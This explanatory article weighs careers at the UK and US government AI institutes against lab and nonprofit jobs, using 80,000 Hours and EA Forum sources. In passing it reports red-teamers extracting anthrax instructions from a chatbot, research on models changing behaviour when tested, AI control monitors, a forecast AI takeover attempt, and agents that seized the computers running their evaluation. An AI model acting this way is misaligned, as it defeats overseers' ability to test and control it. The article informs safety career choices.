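# Should safety-minded people take jobs at government AI safety institutes? The debate at 80,000 Hours and on the EA Forum

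## The government AI institutes and the community that advises on joining them

A researcher or policy specialist who worries about the risks of advanced AI can work on them at a government institute, which tests and studies the most advanced models, or at a lab, meaning a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that develops those models. A third option is a nonprofit such as METR, which measures whether models have dangerous capabilities and is not part of a government or a developer. The same person may well have offers from all three.

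The institutes are the newest of these employers. Britain and the United States founded theirs in late 2023, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours discusses whether safety-minded people should join them in its guides, as do posters on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The debate is spread across career reviews, short posts, comment threads and podcast episodes, with no central text. Many of these pieces were written when the institutes were quite different from what they are at the end of 2026.

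### What institute staff do

The best public description of the daily work comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which covers the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Reporters watched four members of the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests but eventually gave full instructions after the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts. The same team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. After each exercise, the staff pass their findings to the AI company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

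Other staff measure what models can do without restrictions. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. By May 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. The institute also does longer-term research, for instance on whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and on how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions. It publishes some of this work but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies.

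Institute staff also advise ministers and officials. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, quoted to a parliamentary committee from a letter the UK AISI had sent him (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute published the letter, signed by its two directors, the same day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). In it, the institute said that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham told the committee that he wanted a G-20 accord on AI when Britain hosts the group's summit in 2027. Few technical staff anywhere can get their judgement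 in front of a head of government so directly. However, the accord is still only an aim, and the letter is better evidence of access to the Prime Minister than of influence over what he does.

### The UK institute since 2023

The UK AISI goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads. The government formed a Frontier AI Taskforce, which grew into the AI Safety Institute that Sunak announced in November 2023 at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, explains that it was put inside the state because governments needed technical expertise about AI close to where they make decisions.

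In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute would explicitly stop focusing on societal issues such as bias and AI-fuelled disinformation. Its remaining remit is close to what safety-minded people care about most, though the new name could suggest a retreat from the concerns that drew them to the institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. That October, Lloyd (2025), a government minister, listed the institute's subjects in *AI Security Institute* as cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems.

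By May 2026 the UK AISI had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government backing. The New York Times compared that sum with the $10 million that the US institute receives in a year, which overstates the difference because the £360 million seems to cover several years. The Associated Press later put the US budget at about one-eighth of the UK AISI's annual budget, which implies that the UK institute receives something like $80 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October.

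The institute's place in government has also changed. When Burnham took office in July 2026, he disbanded its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that a minister told the Lords the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. One peer, Lionel Tarassenko, objected that such a reorganisation takes about a year, long enough for three generations of frontier models. The institute's leadership has changed too. An interim director was in charge in May, two new directors signed the November letter, and the recruitment page includes endorsements from a former chief scientist and a former research director.

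That page also sets out the practical terms. Staff get access to several advanced models before release, ample computing power and some freedom to publish. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but policy and operations staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Some jobs need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Salaries below the senior leadership go up to £145,000 a year, and many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. In late November 2026, the page listed no open technical roles.

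### What the UK institute can and cannot demand

The UK AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. Its researchers also do not learn how the leading models are trained. When a Member of Parliament asked in July 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, the minister replied that the government believed most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing expert regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

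Access to models therefore depends on companies agreeing to cooperate. In May 2024 a Commons committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Two years later the problem seemed to be solved. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. The UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. In June a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations given both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

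In September, Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1. This was reportedly the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The British government replied that just the week before, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had checked them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

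By 12 October the US administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. He was more careful when asked whether the deal would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Early access to unreleased models is one of the main things the institute can offer a researcher that most outside employers cannot, and in September 2026 first a company and then a foreign government showed that they could interrupt it.

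### The US institute under three names

The American institute has had much more trouble. The Biden administration created it in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its job was to develop standards and guidelines for safe AI and to evaluate the security of new models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher well known in safety circles, became its head of AI safety in 2024.

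Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office in January 2025, but this did not abolish the institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. Two weeks later, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, choosing those still on probation, which in US agencies typically lasts for the first year in a job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. The institute survived, although Meyer had judged it "effectively done for", and in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The threat still matters to people considering a job there, because new hires start on probation, when they are easiest to dismiss.

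The name change came with a shift in emphasis away from safety and towards standards and innovation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The administration also chose to ask developers to submit new models for voluntary review rather than require testing. In April 2026 the government hired a director, Collin Burns, and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months, and his resignation was confirmed on 20 July. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

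By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems. In the autumn it took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

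An Associated Press investigation in November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that CAISSI still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the centre would soften or bury its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could be true. As far as public reporting shows, nothing had changed by early December 2026.

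Jobs at the two government institutes can be very different, so advice about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. The UK AISI is growing, has influence with the Prime Minister and publishes at least part of its work. CAISI has about an eighth of the funding and no settled leadership, but it is part of the US government, which has the most direct power over the leading American labs, and it has a role in that government's plans for testing models before release.

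### The community giving the advice

Much of that advice comes from people in or near effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Whether to take jobs at government AI institutes gets so much attention there because many of its members have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best uses of a career.

80,000 Hours is the movement's best-known source of career advice. Named after the number of hours in a typical working life, it publishes career reviews, runs a podcast and a job board, and advises people one to one. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation (known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025) that also funds work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours' career review *Technical governance* lists Coefficient Giving among the organisations where readers might look for work, and discloses the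 funding there.

The EA Forum is the movement's public discussion site. Anyone can post there, so a carefully researched essay may appear alongside a job advertisement or a short post questioning an employer. The most useful reply is sometimes several levels down in the comments. LessWrong, its older sister site, covers human reasoning and, increasingly, AI. The two sites share many readers and writers, and people often publish the same post on both.

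Writers in all these places use a few common terms. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if you take a job and what would have happened if you hadn't. *Replaceability* is the extent to which the next-best candidate would have done the same work. If the runner-up for a red-team post would have found nine of the ten flaws you find, your contribution in that job is closer to one flaw than to ten, though the runner-up is now free to do something useful elsewhere. *Career capital* means the skills, contacts and credentials that increase a person's later impact, and it can make a job worth taking even for someone who expects to achieve little in it.

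## What 80,000 Hours tells readers about government institute jobs

80,000 Hours recommends government work on AI in its career reviews, advertises posts at the UK AISI on its job board, and argues on its podcast that the American institute gets far too little money. None of these assesses the institutes as employers. The reviews cover whole fields in which an institute job is one option among many, the job board's staff vet individual vacancies, and the podcast's hosts and guests give their own opinions. Readers have to piece the advice together, and some of it is several years old.

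### Career reviews

80,000 Hours' older advice made a general case for working in the US government. *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) argued that there might be room for hundreds of people to build expertise and move into influential posts. To support this, it divided the discretionary federal budget by the number of staff, which gave rough figures of about $700,000 a year for each federal employee and $425 million for each political appointee. (These figures fit a budget of about $1.7 trillion, not the $1.2 trillion given in the text.) It admitted that this method counts the same money several times and probably exaggerates the influence of junior staff.

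This argument doesn't apply well to an institute. CAISI controls very little money by federal standards, and whatever influence it has comes from what its staff learn about AI models. Another point in the same article applies better. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they more often did good by stopping harmful policies than by starting helpful ones, and a technical expert can stop a harmful policy without controlling a budget.

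Britain entered 80,000 Hours' advice in 2023, in a review of AI governance careers that it condensed for the EA Forum that year. 80,000 Hours expected the US government to remain the most significant player because it has jurisdiction over the leading labs and much of the chip supply chain. It thought work in other governments generally had less expected impact but could complement American work. For instance, US officials might follow if Britain took serious steps to understand and regulate AI. The British body was still a taskforce then.

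The 2023 review also advised readers not to plan a career around taking a government post for its immediate impact, but said such a post might be worth taking if the chance came up. Researchers who join an institute to test the next model are more or less taking a post for its immediate impact. 80,000 Hours wrote this advice before the institutes were hiring many staff, when people usually got into government by slowly working their way up or taking a series of policy jobs.

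80,000 Hours wrote most warmly about the institutes in March 2024, in a short newsletter piece called *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*. The charity was "excited to see many promising opportunities" at the UK institute and noted that the Commerce Department was setting up an American one. The piece mainly argued that people with technical backgrounds too easily assume safety research is their only path. Experts in Washington had told the charity that policy employers often prize even a bachelor's degree in computer science. That is useful evidence of demand for technical people, but it has little bearing on whether the institutes, both only a few months old, were good places to work.

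By November 2025 the charity was giving more attention to where in government people should work. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* offers five rules of thumb for choosing an employer:

- Early in a career, put career capital ahead of working on AI, even if that means answering phones in a congressional office.
- Start from the AI risk that seems most important and work backwards to the policies that could reduce it.
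- Look for places that control money or rules, or that can reliably influence those that do.
- Get into position before a crisis opens a "policy window", as biosecurity specialists had done before COVID-19.
- Take personal fit seriously, since a poor fit often leads to burnout.

The guide cites CAISI, as it was then, as an example of what federal agencies do. 80,000 Hours says the centre leads evaluations of American and adversary AI systems and builds ways to measure capabilities, safety and reliability, including tests for misuse and loss of control. The description doesn't mention the centre's small budget or the dismissals that had threatened it earlier that year. In the guide's conclusion, 80,000 Hours recommends the Commerce Department as a whole rather than the centre specifically.

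CAISSI does better on some of the five rules than on others. 80,000 Hours suggests that readers who worry most about an AI takeover work on requirements to evaluate powerful systems before deployment, and few people in the US government do work closer to that subject than CAISSI's testers. But the centre can't compel developers to submit their models, so its influence depends on whether more powerful officials listen to it. 80,000 Hours also calls federal agency hiring opaque and bureaucratic, says applicants may wait months for a reply, and suggests fellowships as a way around much of the process.

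80,000 Hours published separate reviews of technical governance and of policy work in the US government in 2026. It labels both careers "Recommended", meaning that either "may be the best way for you to have a social impact" if you are well suited to it. The label follows an in-depth investigation of technical governance and a medium-depth investigation of US government work.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* mainly argues that putting policies into practice is often harder than thinking of them. Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while the increase came from illegal fentanyl. The charity expects AI risks to change in a similar way, so rules that look obvious today may miss later threats.

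80,000 Hours also argues that officials need technical colleagues who can foresee gaps in a rule and who understand what a model evaluation can and can't show. Its example is chip exports. When the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, it set a performance threshold, and within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design with one specification altered just enough to fall below it. This is the best argument for institute work in any of the reviews, but 80,000 Hours never quite applies it to the institutes. It names NIST, CAISI's parent agency, as a producer of standards and benchmarks, and mentions CAISI only as a place where graduates of a training course have found work.

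80,000 Hours thinks US government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance careers, because even small policies can have large effects and mistakes are hard to reverse. It also warns that most colleagues won't prioritize AI safety. One harm it lists is sending the message that the risks are under control when they aren't. Testing institutes are especially exposed to this, because if one examines a model and the company releases it a week later, people may well assume that the model passed, whatever the testers found.

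Government policy jobs also often involve long hours, high turnover and low job security. Technical governance work pays much less than industry, and the gap widens with seniority. Many US government roles, mainly congressional staff jobs and political appointments, are partisan, so a past political donation can keep someone out while the other party holds power. Career officials are supposed to serve any administration, although CAISI's recent troubles suggest that this gives them limited protection from politics.

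80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. This advice is slightly at odds with the claim in the same review that even fairly junior staff can make a big difference because decision makers defer to experts. The advice makes most sense for a generalist who plans to rise through a department, and less sense for a machine learning researcher who would be doing expert work at an institute from the first week. 80,000 Hours also makes an exception for people who already have a lot of career capital from outside government.

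Neither 2026 review includes the UK AISI, and the November 2025 guide covers only the United States, probably because 80,000 Hours has long thought that Washington matters most. But most US federal jobs require citizenship, while the UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts. The reviews are therefore least useful to the many non-American readers for whom the UK institute is the more realistic choice.

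### The job board

These readers are more likely to find openings on 80,000 Hours' job board, where the page *UK Government, AI Security Institute* has listed six roles. That number changes, and the institute's own site recently had no technical vacancies. *UK Government*, a separate page for the wider civil service, has listed ten roles. The board also includes AI policy jobs in the US government.

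The page for the UK AISI describes an organisation that gives governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI and works out solutions for governments and developers to adopt. The description is accurate but omits the institute's dependence on companies' cooperation. For further reading, the page links to the March 2024 newsletter piece and the charity's general article on preventing an AI catastrophe.

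The heading on 80,000 Hours' *Jobs* page calls the vacancies "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". 80,000 Hours is more modest in the job board's FAQ. It says staff take a longer look at a role when they are unsure about it or don't know the organisation well, and sometimes consult outside experts, but other checks can take less than a minute. It also acknowledges that its time and expertise are limited, and says that listing a job means "we endorse the role, not the organisation".

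That distinction matters most for jobs at labs, over which users of the EA Forum and LessWrong have repeatedly criticised the charity. In May 2023 one user wrote privately to its staff about vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic that seemed to have little to do with safety, such as jobs in IT support, product management and prompt engineering. The user also objected that applicants weren't warned about the companies' past behaviour. The charity removed one software engineering job, which looked more focused on improving AI capabilities than it had in the original advertisement, but changed little else.

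The user made the complaint public nine months later. 80,000 Hours replied that it did not think safety research at the labs was harmful on balance, and that for some readers even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best career step. Others asked whether the charity's recommendation improved a lab's reputation, or proposed a job board where people could publicly dispute the value of each vacancy. A guest on the charity's podcast told the host, Rob Wiblin, that the charity's guidelines on lab jobs were very wrong. He did not object to people taking real safety roles at a lab if they had checked that it was doing legitimate safety work.

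The charity later made a partial concession. In mid-2024, after a series of damaging news stories about OpenAI, the head of the job board said he had lost confidence in the company's commitment to existential safety. The board would now list only information security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI. It kept those listings because the staff believed that people could do good work on a key problem even inside an organisation whose mission the staff disagreed with.

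This is a defensible way to run a job board, but in practice the staff judge employers as well as roles. Conor Barnes, who leads the board, has described taking down every opening from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, after reading news about it, and not announcing the decision. So readers can infer from a listing that the employer has met some minimum standard, but not how far it exceeds that standard. If an employer is missing, the staff may have rejected it, or it may have had no suitable vacancies.

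The main objection to listing lab jobs is that new staff help a company build more powerful models. This hardly applies to government institutes, whose job is to test other organisations' models. The complaint that listings lack warnings is more relevant to them. Someone who goes straight from the job board to an application for the UK AISI may not realise that a lab or a foreign government can interrupt the institute's early access to models, as happened in September 2026.

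### The podcast

The podcast's recent episodes are much more urgent than the reviews. In 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US institute, predicts much faster progress in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. He thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. The episode notes describe the institute, now called CAISI, as the US government's main AI agency.

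Other episodes emphasize that agency's small budget. 80,000 Hours opens its notes to an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, by noting that the military's marching bands cost 25 times the institute's budget. In a monologue after the November 2026 elections, Wiblin put CAISSI's budget at about $15 million a year and said that Britain spends roughly 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy.

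Wiblin's 50-to-1 ratio compares British and American spending relative to the size of each economy. The American economy is seven or eight times the size of the British one, so his figures imply British spending of around $100 million a year, reasonably close to the $80 million or so implied by the Associated Press's comparison of the two institutes. If the marching-band comparison uses the same $15 million for the American institute, the bands cost about $375 million.

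The American institute has been short of money from the start. In the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a former senior staff member said that Congress never authorised or funded it, and that it relied on "basically couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. This could make a job there more or less attractive to an applicant, because one more capable researcher makes a bigger difference in a small team, but an underfunded institute can hire fewer people and give them less computing power.

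Wiblin aims these figures mainly at Congress. He wants it to use must-pass funding bills to build up CAISSI, where he thinks US AI regulation will probably be based. If he is right, people who join now could already be there when the centre gains real powers, much as the charity's advice on policy windows recommends. But he concedes that Congress is well short of the votes to pass tough rules over a presidential veto. He thinks meaningfully slowing the AI race will probably take another shock as big as the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation.

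Muehlhauser draws a different conclusion from the shortage. "Most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist," he says, and he wants people to found independent organisations that evaluate models, investigate accidents and check companies' safety claims. 80,000 Hours reports that many such projects could attract philanthropic money but that few people are willing to build them. The episode also helps Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, find people to fund. Muehlhauser may be right about the gap, but he is hardly a neutral guide to whether a talented person should fill it or join CAISI.

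In another monologue, Wiblin pleaded with all staff at AI companies to reassess whether their current job is their best opportunity for impact, and to move if it isn't. He argued that helping to advance AI capabilities looks worse than it used to, that the companies need less and less help with purely commercial work, and that new opportunities elsewhere are worth considering. But he also said that employees have a shrinking window in which to organise and influence their companies, and in a separate episode he called for more of them to speak up from inside. His plea is mainly a warning against staying in a lab job out of habit, and the episode notes don't specifically recommend moving to government institutes.

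Wiblin sees the matter as urgent because labs may soon hand AI research over to AI systems, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks could become possible in 2027, or otherwise in 2028 or 2029. This is in some tension with the charity's written advice. In its November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours said that building some career capital was often still worthwhile, except for people highly confident that AI would match human abilities by about 2027. The guide also advises people who want jobs that need a security clearance to apply at least nine months before they want to start. Someone who shares Clark's timeline and applies for such a job in December 2026 would start in the autumn of 2027 at the earliest, and would need to expect to do useful work almost immediately to justify the wait.

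## How the value of an institute job is compared with a lab or nonprofit job

People who compare these jobs rarely write out a calculation, but most of their arguments concern one part of the same sum. Take the useful work you would do in the job, subtract what the next-best candidate would have done, and multiply by the chance that somebody acts on the work:

value of taking the job = (your output − the runner-up's output) × chance that the institution acts on it

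Then do the same for the other job and compare the two.

Here is an example with invented numbers. At an institute, you would produce 10 units of useful research and the runner-up for the job would produce 7. At a lab, you would produce 12 because the equipment is better. The runner-up there would produce 11 because so many good people apply. In this example, the lab always acts on the research.

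| Invented situation | Institute | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's work always leads to action | (10 − 7) × 1 = 3 | (12 − 11) × 1 = 1 |
| It leads to action 30% of the time | (10 − 7) × 0.3 = 0.9 | 1 |
| It leads to action 30% of the time, and the post would otherwise stay empty | (10 − 0) × 0.3 = 3 | 1 |

You do more work at the lab in every row, but the institute job is worth more in two of the three. If the institute's runner-up would have produced 7, the institute job is worth more as long as its work leads to action more than a third of the time. The threshold falls to a tenth if there is no runner-up. The lab job's value is just as sensitive to assumptions. It triples if the lab's runner-up would have produced 9 instead of 11, and applicants almost never find out who came second.

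The calculation also leaves out what the runner-up does next. If the runner-up for the institute job joins a nonprofit and adds 2 units there, your taking the institute job is worth 5 units instead of 3. But the runner-up for the lab job is nearly as good as you and might add 4 units elsewhere, which would raise the value of the lab job to 5 as well. So the usual discount for competitive jobs is probably too large if the rejected candidates do other safety work.

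The comparison also leaves out career capital and harm. A lab job may make someone more useful in five years, but it may also help the lab build dangerous models sooner. Both are hard to measure in the same units as research output, and people who otherwise agree about the jobs often disagree about these effects.

### Whether anyone acts on the work

In 2024, after several people left OpenAI, a LessWrong user called Akash argued that lab staff should seriously consider quitting to work in or around government. Akash wanted everyone on a lab's governance team, and many technical researchers, to spend at least two hours thinking about their alternatives. In Akash's view, people at labs had already thought a lot about advanced AI, and competition between companies limited what any of them could change. Officials were still unsure what to do, so someone who could explain a specific threat to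 them might have a real effect on policy.

Another user replied that this could cause "evaporative cooling", where the people most concerned about safety leave and the labs have almost nobody left who shares that concern. Akash agreed that a mass departure would be worrying, but thought that higher pay, less bureaucracy and the excitement of lab work would keep more than enough of these people at the labs. Akash also saw a stronger case for staying at OpenAI, which had just lost safety staff, than at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A third user pointed out that governments hire slowly, and saw nothing wrong with staying at a lab until a government made an offer with a start date.

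The disagreement is partly about what to count as output. A lab can probably replace a safety researcher with someone who runs experiments almost as well, but it may have more trouble finding someone who would also object to a risky release. For a researcher who would object, the gap between 12 and 11 understates the difference between them and their replacement. One person's departure would hardly empty a lab, which supports Akash's view. But many people may read the same advice at once, and Akash didn't say how to tell when enough of them had left.

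The example also assumes, too generously, that labs always act on their researchers' work. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, says that changing a lab from inside is probably far harder than new recruits expect. Many safety-focused employees, some of them very senior, left OpenAI in spring 2024 because they had lost confidence in its leadership. In October 2026 former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). People who leave in protest are not a fair sample of lab staff. Still, if the lab in the example acted on only half of the research, the lab job's value would fall to 0.5, and the institute job would be worth more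 even at 30%.

Joseph Bloom, who leads a team at the UK AISI, made a fuller argument for the institute in 2026. While recruiting on LessWrong, he described the jobs as likely to be very high impact, and a reader asked for his reasons. Bloom gave what he called a quick, personal answer, which depended on how much political will there turns out to be. If there is a lot, which he thought might be the less likely case, it matters greatly whether governments know which rules would work, and Britain could be quite influential. If there is little, he said, the institute can still make it easier for labs to behave well. It can also create pressure for slight improvements by showing that a safeguard fails or finding a flaw in a company's safety argument.

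Bloom's argument is a good reply to the fear that the job becomes worthless as soon as ministers lose interest, but it is a less convincing reason to choose the institute over a nonprofit. When political will is low, the institute would do much the same work as METR, and Bloom himself said METR's review of a sabotage report could play a similar role. His case then depends on the institute's relationships with labs, officials and technical specialists, which he thinks make it particularly well placed to influence them.

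Bloom put no probabilities on his two cases, but Britain has since moved towards the first. When the Prime Minister quoted the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to MPs on 30 November, he said his intervention had come from the institute as well as from conversations with labs and other leaders. The transcript that Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* also includes four principles that Burnham wanted other countries to discuss. They are that people should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how companies manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends. The third principle covers much of the institute's current work, but Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the labs, and nonprofits could also supply them.

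Labs remain free to ignore the institute's findings. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A single figure such as 30% therefore obscures the difference between the institute's very good chance of getting a hearing from ministers and its unknown chance of changing what a lab does when the lab disagrees.

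### What a researcher can do in each place

Geoffrey Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*, gave two main reasons for moving to the institute in April 2024, after leading safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. First, he thought safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI, and that every existing technique still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it. He therefore saw great value in making the risks public so that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices. Second, he thought technical work close to policy lacked people, especially senior researchers, even more than the rest of AI safety did. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

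Irving also wrote in his essay that he believed safety work inside labs both improves safety and speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments that the benefits outweigh the risks were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day", and was relieved to be doing work he was confident was good overall. This reason is more about his peace of mind than about impact, but peace of mind could still affect output, since people who doubt the value of their work may well do less of it or leave.

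The case for lab safety work is strongest for research that needs a lab's resources. *Reasons for and against* lists examples such as testing whether an unreleased model has crossed a danger threshold, deliberately building models with dangerous traits to study them, and working out how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The essay also argues that lab researchers can get their work used sooner. An outsider's idea helps only if someone at the lab reads it, likes it and uses it, whereas a lab researcher has a manager whose job includes arguing for the work. If powerful AI is only a couple of years away, labs may not adopt outsiders' ideas in time.

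It argues against joining a lab at about the same length. New recruits mostly speed up a research plan that someone else chose. Their views tend to drift towards those of their colleagues, who may be less worried than they are, and their shares in the company give them a reason to go along with them. The company may use their research as publicity while doing little about safety, and may restrict what they can say in public. Outside bodies, including government institutes, can openly dispute a company's claim that a model was safe to release.

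One commenter thought that people work at labs mainly for money and status, but also found the choice reasonable on altruistic grounds. Another doubted how much the labs' infrastructure helps, writing that it makes bigger experiments possible but small ones more of a nuisance than they would be outside a lab.

Government jobs offer some opportunities that labs and most nonprofits don't. *Techies Wanted*, an EA Forum post urging people with technical backgrounds to consider policy, includes a secondhand story about an influential policymaker who did not know that adapting an existing model takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. Learning this apparently persuaded the policymaker to support restricting the open release of some models. One anecdote is weak evidence, but it is a plausible example of how a technical person could be more valuable advising policymakers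 than running one more experiment. The post also notes that government tests might one day carry legal force, while a nonprofit's tests could do so only if a government adopted them.

Irving returned to the comparison two years later in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), where he announced that he was leaving to start a nonprofit for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He was leaving for family reasons, which involved moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he called the institute his favourite job so far. His departure is therefore weak evidence of how he ranks the institute against a nonprofit.

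When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside a lab. He later wrote, "This was a bad take!" Some work is easiest in a lab, particularly if it needs very large training runs or full access to the newest models' internals. But people at labs easily come to see that work as the important part, and he blamed this, along with culture and some groupthink, for the narrow range of strategies that labs pursue.

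The history of AI control supports him. Control researchers look for ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. *Reasons for and against* credits Redwood Research, a nonprofit, with pioneering the field. When the UK AISI began working on control, no developer had such defences in place, so the institute's researchers had to invent some and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving does not claim that the institute caused this, and it may not have, but the labs got the idea from outside.

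Irving concluded that the institute's work sometimes benefits from happening inside government and sometimes from the institute being an independent research organisation full of talented people. A nonprofit can match the second advantage. Someone who wants to develop alignment theory at the institute might do just as well at Irving's new organisation, while someone who wants to brief ministers on a model before its release would lose a lot by going there. As an example of the advantage of being inside government, Irving says that in his first few days officials asked him to help get the technical details right in the Seoul commitments, promises AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. He also says that much more goes on behind the scenes, but readers can't check this.

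### Who would take the job otherwise

*Reasons for and against* says that lab safety teams have far more applicants than places, and calls it "pretty unclear" how replaceable a successful candidate is. It also describes AI safety as short of talent. Teams can have many applicants and still be short of talent if only a few applicants can do the work well, or if the teams lack the senior staff to supervise everyone they would like to hire.

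Policy jobs also attract many applicants. More than 3,700 people applied for the policy fellowships described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), although that figure may include applicants for fellowships on other subjects. According to the *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships, and people from its programmes went on to employers including the UK AISI and Google DeepMind. An institute hiring a policy generalist can probably find several capable candidates.

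Applicants have complained for years about how hard it is to find work in AI safety. In an older EA Forum thread, one writer said the movement did a terrible job of telling people this, and wanted organisations to publish how many applicants they reject. Another user expected the market to change fast, and thought technical training would be useful in industry anyway. A third doubted that organisations could grow quickly without becoming less productive. Complaints like these show that many people want the jobs, but they don't show how good the runners-up are.

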